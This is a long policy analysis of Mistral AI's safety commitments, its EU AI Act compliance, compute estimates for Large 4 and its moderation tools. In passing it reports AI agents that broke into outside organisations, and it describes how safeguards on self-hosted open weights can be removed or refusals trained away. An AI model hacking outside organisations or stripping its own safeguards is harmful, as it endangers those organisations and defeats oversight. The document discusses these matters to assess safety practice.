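Mistral had not published a framework when the deadline passed in Paris, its home city. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge. Mistral fell somewhat further short than Meta and xAI, which had at least published documents that could be assessed.

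METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, named Mistral as one of six signatories without a framework in March 2025, and still named the same six in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, and recorded that Mistral had signed the pledge but had not published a framework. Mistral also did not respond to the survey the institute sent the companies in April, which it could easily have used to point out a framework that others had missed.

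The June check is the most recent dated check that covers Mistral by name. Mistral has since released Large 4, which was an obvious occasion to publish a framework, but none was known as of early December 2026.

Mistral may well have a framework that it uses internally, which could do real good even unpublished. It also does some of what the pledge calls for, since red teaming with outside partners is on the list of good practices. But Mistral promised to publish a framework, and the main reason to publish one is to let outsiders compare a company's decisions with rules it wrote beforehand. When Mistral launched the preview of Large 4 on 6 October, it said both that red teaming was under way and that the weights would be out by the end of the month. Without a published threshold, nobody outside Mistral can say what the testers would have had to find to stop the release.

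### How the other signatories did

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Ten of those twelve were among the 16 that signed in Seoul, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later.

| Position in December 2025, according to METR | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
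| Published something narrower or different | IBM (a summary of how it already governs AI), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The company most like Mistral is probably Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which also releases capable open-weight models and signed the Seoul pledge. It still had no framework of its own in June 2026, though its staff helped write the general proposal for open-weight developers that Concordia AI published. DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either, but they never signed the pledge.

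Mistral is therefore in a minority, but not a tiny one. It stands out among otherwise similar companies, since all five of the other Western companies that the Future of Life Institute examined had published a framework.

Publishing a safety framework has not made companies keep their promises, however. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model came near a danger threshold. Anthropic had replaced its promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaved differently. The expert reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its pause commitments.

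These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, under which a company must not release a model whose risk it cannot bring below the threshold, whatever its rivals do. A respectable argument for the changes is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, but that was just as true when all four companies signed in May 2024.

The reviewers also complained that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds, so it is often unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its safety advisory group, and xAI for having no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

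I think Mistral's failure to publish a framework matters, even though Anthropic weakened the promise in its own. Outsiders know about Anthropic's change because they can read both the old promise and the new one. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. Nobody outside Mistral knows whether it has any thresholds, so nobody outside could tell if it weakened them.

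### The defences Mistral could offer

Mistral has made one public defence that comes close to the subject. When the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade in July 2026, partly over the missing framework, Mistral told reporters that the institute's approach penalises open models. In the statement, which appears in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said businesses using its open-weight models can build in whatever safety controls they need. It also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

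This repeats Mensch's position from 2023, and it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework. The Seoul text has no exemption for open weights, and its security controls cover only *unreleased* weights, so some signatories were clearly expected to release theirs. Meta has also released open models, and its framework lists open release as one of the options the company must plan for when it assesses a model. Publishing a framework would also make Mistral's approach to safety less closed. Outsiders can examine an open model freely, but only after its release, when nobody can recall it.

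A better defence would be that the pledge doesn't apply to Mistral's models, though the company does not seem to have argued this. The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, only a few companies have such a model at any one time. Mensch wrote in June 2026 that Mistral did not yet own the best language models, and the company's own figures are consistent with that. When it released the weights of Large 4, Mistral reported that graders in blind comparisons of code preferred the model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time.

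The strict reading would excuse most of the signatories, and two governments are unlikely to have gathered 16 companies to make a promise that applied to only four of them. Cohere, G42 and Naver were not leading the field either, and they published frameworks. METR has drafted a sample framework for developers that have not reached the frontier. Thresholds are also useful only if a company sets them before a model reaches them, and the deadline for publishing was a date that did not depend on how capable a company's models were.

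Mistral's marketing has made this defence harder to use. In October it called Large 4 one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity, and said the model ranked in the top five on an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws. On one test in that index, which involves reproducing a real flaw and then patching it, Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Mistral acknowledged that several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused the task, so the result partly reflects which models refuse. Still, a cyber threshold is meant for models that can reproduce real flaws and don't refuse to do so.

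The definition of frontier AI leaves unclear whether a model must match the best models in general or only in one dangerous field. The second reading makes more sense because companies set their thresholds field by field, and it makes Large 4 at least a borderline case. If a model must match the best in general, Large 4 probably falls outside the pledge, and Mistral could fairly say so.

Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, which calls for a safety framework for systemic-risk models. The code dates from July 2025, five months after the Seoul deadline, so it cannot explain why Mistral missed that deadline, though Mistral could argue that European rules have since overtaken the pledge. Even then, showing a framework to regulators would not fulfil a promise to publish one. Anthropic publishes both its own policy and a compliance framework that uses legal definitions of risk. Mistral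 could publish a single document that served both purposes.

Commercial secrecy is not much of an excuse either. Signatories may withhold sensitive details, but that only justifies publishing a shorter framework. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have secrets to protect, and all three have published frameworks.

The pledge is voluntary, so nobody can fine Mistral for ignoring it. That is the plainest defence left, but the choice was whether to sign, and Mistral got credit for signing in 2024, alongside companies many times its size. The Midas Project warned about companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises while failing to follow through". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that lawmakers are increasingly writing safety frameworks into reporting requirements, so companies may not remain free to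 ignore such promises.

Under the pledge, signatories could also change course honestly by announcing the change and explaining it. Mistral does not appear to have done this, though a single paragraph would have been enough to say that its models were behind the frontier and that it would publish a framework once they caught up.

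## Mistral, the EU AI Act and the code of practice

Unlike the Seoul pledge, the EU's AI Act has an enforcer. Mistral campaigned against part of the Act before it passed, asked for a delay after it became law, and then signed the code of practice that helps companies comply with it.

### The 2023 campaign against rules for models

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 was mostly about uses of AI. It set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and contained little about the underlying models. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the European Parliament wanted to add duties for developers of foundation models, the general models that other companies build products on. The Parliament voted for this in June 2023, two months after Mistral was founded.

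Mistral's best-connected advocate was Cédric O, who was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022 and then became an adviser to the company and a shareholder in it. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. That autumn he said the Act could kill Mistral. The French government had meanwhile put both O and Mensch on its committee on generative AI, so both were advising the state on technology sold by a company they had a stake in.

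Mensch set out the company's case in a long post on X in November 2023. He supported hard law on the safety of products, such as a diagnostic tool for hospitals, and thought the original Act had found a reasonable balance. But he compared a foundation model to an engine, and said it made no sense to regulate an engine apart from its use. He argued that if application builders had to meet strict rules, they would demand safer models, and developers would compete to supply them. He thought heavier rules for the most powerful models would leave that part of the market to established companies with many lawyers. He also wrote that the voluntary commitments proposed at the time had little value. Mistral signed a voluntary commitment in Seoul six months later.

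His argument works well for ordinary product failures, because a hospital that is liable for a bad diagnosis will check a model carefully before buying it. The argument works badly for catastrophic misuse, because someone who downloads a model to get help with a nerve agent isn't selling an application and won't comply with rules for those who are. The Act's high-risk list doesn't help either, since it is about areas such as hiring, credit and policing. In a case like this, the developer is the only party the law can reach before the harm happens.

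That same month, France, Germany and Italy took a position close to Mistral's, proposing in a joint paper that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. It's hard to say how much Mistral influenced this, since Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had also lobbied, and the French government had its own reasons for wanting a national champion. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of the Act, told the newspaper La Tribune that Mistral was defending its business, not the general interest.

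Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept duties for models. All general-purpose models got light duties, those that pose "systemic risk" got heavier ones, and open-source models were excused from some of the light ones. Mistral failed to keep duties off models, but it got a few things it wanted. Mensch had argued in his post that if lawmakers insisted on singling out risky models, they should go by tests of the finished model or, failing that, by the computing power used to train it, which is the measure the Act uses.

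In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also took a small stake, and released its best model without publishing the weights. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said the talk of European champions seemed to have been a front for Big Tech's lobbying. That probably goes too far, since Mistral had plenty of its own reasons to oppose the rules. But the deal undercut the claim that regulating Mistral lightly would keep Europe independent of American companies.

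### A request for delay and a signature in one month

The Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2025. On 3 July a group of European companies wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asking her to suspend these duties. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) named Mistral as one of the companies behind the letter, and DIGIT, a technology news site, listed Mensch as a signatory. Counts of the signatories range from 46 in The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) to 49 in DIGIT.

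The signatories wrote as members of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 120 industrial companies and AI developers, and asked for a two-year "clock-stop". According to Silicon Canals, they wanted enforcement to wait until practical standards and guidance were ready, for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Bloomberg Law reported that the request covered the rules on the most powerful models. The signatories argued that simpler, more predictable rules would help start-ups as well as large firms. China Daily reported that the American government and American technology firms had also lobbied for a delay.

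The Commission turned them down the next day. "There is no grace period, there is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

On 10 July the Commission received the finished code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for models. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Model developers were consulted, but there seems to be no public record of what part, if any, Mistral played in the drafting. By 29 July Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that they would sign, while Meta had refused, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*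 lists Mistral as one of 21 companies that have signed the whole code.

Mensch asked for a two-year delay, and within the same month Mistral agreed to comply. These positions are compatible, since a company can think a deadline is too early and still meet it. Once the Commission had refused the delay, the duties were going to apply in August regardless, and the code offered the easiest way to meet them. The Commission promises the code's signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way. The letter's signatories had also complained about missing guidance, and the code provided some a week later.

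But if that is why Mistral signed, the signature is weak evidence of what its leaders think about catastrophic risk. Someone who believed that advanced AI was close to becoming very dangerous would be very unlikely to ask for the rules on the most powerful models to be delayed until 2027. Mistral deserves some credit for signing, since Meta's refusal shows that companies had a choice. Refusing would probably have hurt Mistral more than it hurt Meta, though, because Mistral markets itself to European governments and banks as the supplier that operates under European law.

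There is a bigger tension between the 2025 letter and Mensch's position in 2023, which was that applications should face firm law and models none. In the letter he asked for a delay to both sets of rules. He could answer that nobody can follow rules for applications before the technical standards exist. That is a fair point about timing, but the rules for applications were supposed to make rules for models unnecessary.

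In 2026 the EU granted part of the request. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission's powers over model developers began on schedule, according to the Chinese-language report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Europe now has roughly the reverse of what Mensch proposed, because the rules for models are enforceable and most of the rules for risky applications are postponed. His theory that pressure on application builders would make models safer therefore won't be properly tested for at least another year.

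### The duties that apply to every model

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies can choose which to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral signed all three, but which ones matter in practice depends on the model.

Under the transparency chapter, a developer fills in a standard form for each model, covering matters such as its design, training data, and the computing power and energy it used. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes the details. The developer keeps the form for ten years and, when asked, gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer also has 14 days to answer companies that build on the model. The code encourages developers to publish the information but doesn't require it. Under the copyright chapter,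 developers promise, among other things, not to get around paywalls when they collect training data and to respect websites' instructions to automated crawlers.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set conditions for the exemption on the licence and on making money from the model, as well as requiring published weights. Mistral planned to release Large 4 under its own custom licence, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). The model may therefore fall outside the exemption even if it poses no systemic risk.

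The Act separately requires a public summary of each model's training data. This requirement has little to do with catastrophic risk, but Mistral's response shows how the company behaves when the law requires it to publish something. Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* is public and covers Ministral 3 8B, a small model from December 2025. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wrote in August 2026 to companies that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright.

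### The safety chapter

The safety and security chapter applies only to signatories that develop systemic-risk models. It is far more detailed than the Seoul pledge, and the AI Office can ask these signatories to show it the results.

The list always includes four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, called them non-negotiable. A company that follows this chapter has to examine loss of control, even though Mensch has described extreme risks as science fiction. It also has to examine manipulation, which is close to the danger he worries about most.

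The developer first writes a safety framework, in which it describes how it will assess risks and what will trigger new testing, such as a certain amount of additional training. It sorts each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its models haven't reached, and says what safeguards each tier requires. It also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. A company might define a tier as a model that can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software without human help, and predict that its models will reach it within a year.

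The developer then applies the framework to the model. It works out how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, estimates how likely and how bad the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a margin for what testing might have missed and for the chance that users will get around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer must add protections and reassess the model, and it may go ahead only once it finds the risk acceptable.

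The developer must do all of this before putting the model on the market. It sends the AI Office the unredacted framework and a model report on the risks it found, how it tested for them and what it did about them. After release, the developer must watch for problems, give independent evaluators free access and report serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

The public may see little of this. Signatories publish summaries of their framework and model reports only where necessary to deal with the risks, and they don't have to for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. So Mistral could have a complete framework, approved internally and on file in Brussels, without having anything about it on its website.

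There is a good case that an open-weight developer should publish summaries anyway, because application builders need them at least as much as anyone does. If these builders are to be responsible for safety, as Mensch wants, they need to know which dangers the developer tested for, how the model performed, and which protections disappear when somebody runs the weights without a filter.

### Open weights and smaller companies

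The Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that releases the weights of such a model has the same basic duties as one that keeps them private, and some of those duties are harder to meet once the weights are public.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) tells developers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software others may build around the model and the computing power available to run it. As with the Seoul pledge, developers have to include copies without a moderation layer and copies that users have trained to stop refusing, so an honest assessment of Large 4 can't rely much on the chatbot's filters.

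Monitoring is harder too. The suggested methods include watching code repositories and social media, which a developer can still do, and logging how people use a model, which it can't do for copies on other people's machines. If a risk turns out to be unacceptable after release, the listed remedies include restricting use and withdrawing the model from the market, but neither affects weights that people have already downloaded. The chapter's one concession to open-weight models is that developers have to protect their weights from theft only until they publish them.

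Smaller companies get some allowances. For instance, they can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring, and the depth of the assessment should be proportionate to the risk. Mistral has probably outgrown the special treatment, since the EU's category of small mid-cap companies stops at 750 employees and Mistral had about 1,000 by May 2026. Limiting this treatment makes sense, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. But Mistral probably now bears the full burden that Mensch warned about in 2023.

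### Is Large 4 a systemic-risk model?

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations, such as multiplications. The Commission admits in its guidelines that the amount of computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. It is useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

Mistral does not appear to have published a total for Large 4, but outsiders can estimate it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go on making a prediction and four on working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. So:

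training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, so only those active parameters count. They give 294 billion operations per token, so Large 4 crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) puts the active parameters at 52 billion if one includes the layers that turn text into numbers and back. Large 4 would then have crossed the threshold at about 32 trillion tokens.

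Mistral does not appear to have disclosed how many training tokens it used. Other developers of large open models have reported figures above and below the threshold. In 2025, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion.

A second estimate of the total comes from the hardware. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, which Franzen rounds to 4,000, over roughly two months. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the number precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so no training run gets near that speed, and the estimate depends heavily on how close Mistral came.

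| Share of peak speed, over 60 days | Estimated training operations | Training tokens this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 × 10^25 | 17 trillion |
| 20% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 34 trillion |
| 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 50 trillion |
| 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 67 trillion |

Meta reported about 40% for the largest Llama 3 model. Models that switch between groups of parameters, as Large 4 does, usually do worse, but 20% would still be fairly poor, so Large 4 probably crossed the threshold.

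This estimate could be off by a factor of two. "Roughly two months" might include days when many of the chips were idle, or a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. That stage uses chips less efficiently. On the other hand, the Act counts cumulative training, and Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights.

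Large 4 may not be Mistral's first model above the threshold. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* gives Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, as an example of a model above it. That is plausible, because Large 2 uses all of its 123 billion parameters for every token, so training it on 14 trillion tokens would have been enough to cross the threshold. Other lists don't include Mistral. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples, but doesn't present the list as complete.

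A developer whose model meets the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and its estimate of the computing power should be accurate to within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* notes that the notice can fall due before training ends, because developers are supposed to make the estimate before a large run begins. Mistral would be able to estimate the computing power for its own models far more precisely than outsiders who rely on press releases.

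No notification for Large 4 was publicly known as of early December 2026. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but no list naming Large 4 was known. Developers don't have to announce that they have notified the Commission, so Mistral may still have done so. It may also have argued in its notification that Large 4 poses no systemic risk despite its size, which the Act allows.

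If Large 4 is over the threshold and Mistral didn't win that argument, Mistral would have had to have its framework ready by 22 September and finish its risk assessment before the preview on 6 October, not before the weights came out at the end of the month. The preview gave access through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model, and the Act treats this as one way of putting a model on the market. But outside testers were still red teaming the model that day. They may have been adding to a finished assessment, but if they were doing the main part of it, Mistral started too late.

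Even if Large 4 fell just below 10^25, the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities. Mistral advertises the model's strength in cybersecurity, and cyber offence is one of the four risks that developers always have to assess. In 2023 Mensch preferred to judge models by what they can do once finished, and by that test there is a fairly strong case for applying the heavier rules to Large 4.

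### Enforcement so far

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and restrict a model's sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Large 2, have until August 2027 to comply. Mistral gets no grace period for Large 4, which came out two months after enforcement began.

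The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The questions about evaluator access and monitoring are relevant to Mistral because it publishes model weights.

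Virkkunen didn't say which companies had received the requests, and Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them for months. Even a clear "no" would have been hard to interpret, because a company might have been left out for being cooperative or for being too small to worry about.

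The Commission's best-known inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies over agents that had broken into outside organisations. In November the Commission asked them for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No comparable incident involving a Mistral agent is publicly known.

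The closest Mistral has come to trouble under the Act was over chatbots' voting advice. In October 2025 the Dutch privacy regulator examined this advice and shared its findings with the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* that the findings appeared to show early violations of the rules for general-purpose models and could expose all three companies to legal risk. The episode is awkward for Mensch, who has warned about AI and elections. No penalty against Mistral was known as of early December 2026.

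The quiet around Mistral since August 2026 is weak evidence that it complies. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The unit was bound to deal first with agents that hack real organisations. The system also relies on developers to report on themselves. Uuk reports that in November a group of nonprofits, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including how much computing power they used. This would be fairly easy to check for Large 4 because Mistral trained it in its own European data centres. The AI Office could ask for the training logs and quickly establish a figure that outsiders can only estimate.

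## What Mistral publishes about the safety of its models

Mistral's public documents explain in some detail what customers may do with its models and how to filter them, but contain almost nothing about whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power company, or whether it could escape human control. Mistral may have told regulators things that it hasn't told the public.

### From a warning to a set of tools

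In September 2023, Mistral warned on the download page for the chat version of Mistral 7B that the model had no moderation mechanism. The company called the model a quick demonstration and invited others to help make it respect guardrails. This honest warning was nearly all the safety documentation that came with the model.

A month later, in a paper on Mistral 7B, the company proposed a safety prompt, a few sentences of instruction placed before the user's message. It begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. Mistral reported that with this prompt the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in a test. The model still explained how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, while Meta's Llama 2 refused.

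In April 2024 Mistral joined Google, OpenAI and others in promising to guard against AI-generated child abuse material, according to an announcement by Thorn (2024), a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children. That November Mistral began selling access to its moderation layer, which Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) describes as the one its chatbot already used. It introduced a fuller usage policy and new contract terms in 2025, and better filters in 2026.

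| Document or tool | Date | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Downloaded weights |
| Safety prompt | October 2023 | Both, if whoever runs the model adds it |
| Child-safety commitments | April 2024 | Both, though some concern only hosted products |
| Moderation service | November 2024, new version March 2026 | Mistral's chatbot, and any text that a developer sends to the service |
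| Usage policy | November 2025, revised June 2026 | Hosted service, with an exception for audio products |
| Contract terms on AI laws | November 2025 | Customers with a contract, not people who simply download a model |
| Model card for Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Downloaded weights |
| Shieldstral filter | August 2026 | Any model, if someone installs the filter |
| Help and trust pages | Undated | Mostly the hosted service |

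Nearly all the safety measures Mistral added after 2023 are rules for customers to follow or tools for them to switch on. Its publications about the dangers of the models themselves have changed much less.

### What users may not do

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) bans users from generating child abuse material, threats, scams, deliberate misinformation and instructions for self-harm, among other things. The rule most relevant to catastrophic risk bans content about activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development, military and warfare" and running critical infrastructure. The policy has no separate rule for biological or chemical weapons. By September 2026 Mistral had added a clause against creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities, which is quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. According to ConductAtlas' *Security Violations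 and Circumvention Prohibition*, the clause also forbids users to bypass Mistral's safety filters.

The usage policy doesn't apply to Mistral's open models, or to products that run on a customer's or a partner's machines. Someone who downloads a Mistral model to design a weapon may be committing a crime but isn't breaking the policy. The exclusion probably also explains how Mistral can ban military content while advertising its work with defence ministries, since the policy doesn't cover a ministry that runs the models on its own computers.

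Mistral AI's March 2026 terms for customers who run its products themselves require anyone using its audio products, including voice cloning, to obey the usage policy. Mistral could add a similar sentence about weapons to those terms. For free downloads, it would have to put the restriction in the licence, as Meta does with its Llama models. Such a licence wouldn't stop a terrorist, but it would give Mistral a legal basis for acting against a company that built something dangerous on its weights.

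Mistral automatically monitors use of its hosted service, and it can suspend or close an account and report the user to the authorities. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which checks point by point what Mistral disclosed about its Medium 3 model, quotes an exception in the terms of service. Mistral doesn't monitor for abuse on its developer interface when a customer has chosen "zero data retention", under which Mistral doesn't keep the customer's requests. Businesses with confidential records have good reasons to want this option, but it also removes the main way of noticing that someone is repeatedly asking about pathogens. Stanford found no figures on how often Mistral enforces its rules.

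Anyone can report misuse. Until June 2026 people did so by email or through the help centre, and since then Mistral has had a web form, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026). In the same revision of the policy, Mistral replaced a promise to investigate "promptly" with a slightly vaguer one to take the necessary measures "as soon as possible".

When Stanford CRFM checked, Mistral's terms of service prohibited customers from bypassing the moderation or doing "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products. Stanford took this to mean that Mistral had no reward scheme for people who find flaws, no procedure for disclosing them and no legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. That is a lot to infer from a ban on testing, since a company can forbid testing and still welcome reports of flaws. But when Mistral signed the Seoul pledge, it had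 endorsed encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and the ban discourages them. Researchers can attack the open weights on their own machines, but they can't freely test the hosted filters, which the public depends on most.

### How the filters and the safety prompt work

Mistral's moderation model is a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists these as sexual content, hate, violence, dangerous behaviour, crime, self-harm, medical advice, financial advice, legal advice, personal information and jailbreaking (trying to trick a model out of its safety rules). The first version had nine categories. The 2026 version introduced separate categories for danger and crime and added jailbreaking, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411*.

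No category specifically covers CBRN weapons or hacking. A request for a nerve gas recipe would presumably score high for danger or crime, but a customer can't set a stricter limit for weapons than for reckless stunts, because both fall in the same category.

Developers can use the classifier in two ways. Mistral recommends using it as a guardrail, which takes a few lines of configuration that the developer includes with each request or attaches to an agent. The classifier checks each request before it reaches the model. If the score in any category exceeds the developer's limit, Mistral's server blocks the request and returns an error. The developer sets the limits and can turn a category off by setting its limit to 1. The developer also decides whether to block requests when the classifier fails.

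These guardrails check only the input. A question about industrial chemistry might look harmless but still draw a dangerous answer. To catch that, the developer has to use the second method, sending the answer to the moderation service separately and writing code to act on the scores. Mistral AI's *Explore and learn about Mistral's Moderation service* gives a worked example of checking both the input and the answer.

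The safety prompt works differently because it relies on the model to follow it. In 2025, developers could have Mistral add the prompt by turning on a single "safe mode" setting. The prompt costs almost nothing and can discourage bad answers, but a determined user may get the model to ignore it, and it can't help if the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful. Mistral now recommends the guardrails, and its current page on the subject doesn't mention the prompt.

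### One request by three routes

Suppose someone asks a Mistral model how to produce a nerve agent. The protections depend on where the model is running.

| Safeguard | Vibe, Mistral's chatbot | Developer interface | Self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Present | Present until someone trains them away |
| Moderation layer | Mistral runs it | The developer must switch it on | The user must install or connect one |
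| Safety prompt | Mistral controls the instructions | The developer must add it | The user must add it |
| Usage policy | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Monitoring and bans | Mistral can do both | Mistral can do both, but doesn't monitor under zero data retention | Neither |

In Vibe, the person has to get past Mistral's filter and then the model's own refusals, and they could lose their account if they try repeatedly. Mistral doesn't appear to have published the scores at which Vibe blocks a message, so an outsider can find the limits only by testing them, which the terms discourage.

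When the request comes through the developer interface, the outcome depends on the developer. If a company has built a homework helper and set a strict limit for dangerous content, the filter blocks the request before it reaches the model. If the company never added a guardrail, only the model's own refusals are left. In that case the person asking may also be the developer, since anyone can open an account and write a ten-line program. Because the developer has to switch the filter on, it protects a business from its users but does little to protect the public from a developer who wants dangerous content, though Mistral's monitoring might still catch that developer.

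With a self-hosted copy, the person asking can remove any safeguard in the table without Mistral knowing. The only protection they can't remove is the model's lack of knowledge or capability. The request fails if Mistral kept the relevant chemistry out of the training data, or if the model isn't capable enough to be useful. Mistral could report in a model card whether either is true of a given model.

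### What the model cards leave out

On 29 April 2026, Mistral released Medium 3.5, a model with 128 billion parameters that handles conversation, reasoning and coding. It put the weights online with a long model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*. In the card, Mistral explains to engineers how to install the model, which settings to use and how to connect it to tools. It also reports that the model scored 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

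Mistral reports no tests of the model's ability to help with CBRN weapons, its hacking ability, or anything related to loss of control. It also gives no results for refusals and doesn't warn that someone running the weights has no moderation layer. The model card is less informative on that last point than the 2023 note. The only rule on using the model is that people mustn't infringe others' rights, such as intellectual property rights.

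The missing hacking test is the hardest omission to excuse. Two weeks after the release, Mensch told the National Assembly that Mistral's models could find the same flaws as Mythos. If he meant Medium 3.5 and was right, Mistral had just given everyone a capable hacking tool without mentioning it on the model card. A published test would have shown whether he was exaggerating.

Medium 3.5 is typical. For Medium 3, which came out in May 2025, Mistral published scores on more than a dozen benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and reading charts. Stanford CRFM found no risk tests, risk thresholds or named outside testers. It also couldn't find out what data Mistral had used, because the help centre states, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The trust centre mainly covers security and compliance, which have little to do with risks such as bioweapons.

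Mistral's documentation also has a page for the same model, *Mistral Medium 3*, that is more like a product label. It shows speed as a row of lightning bolts and performance as a row of light bulbs, followed by a list of features.

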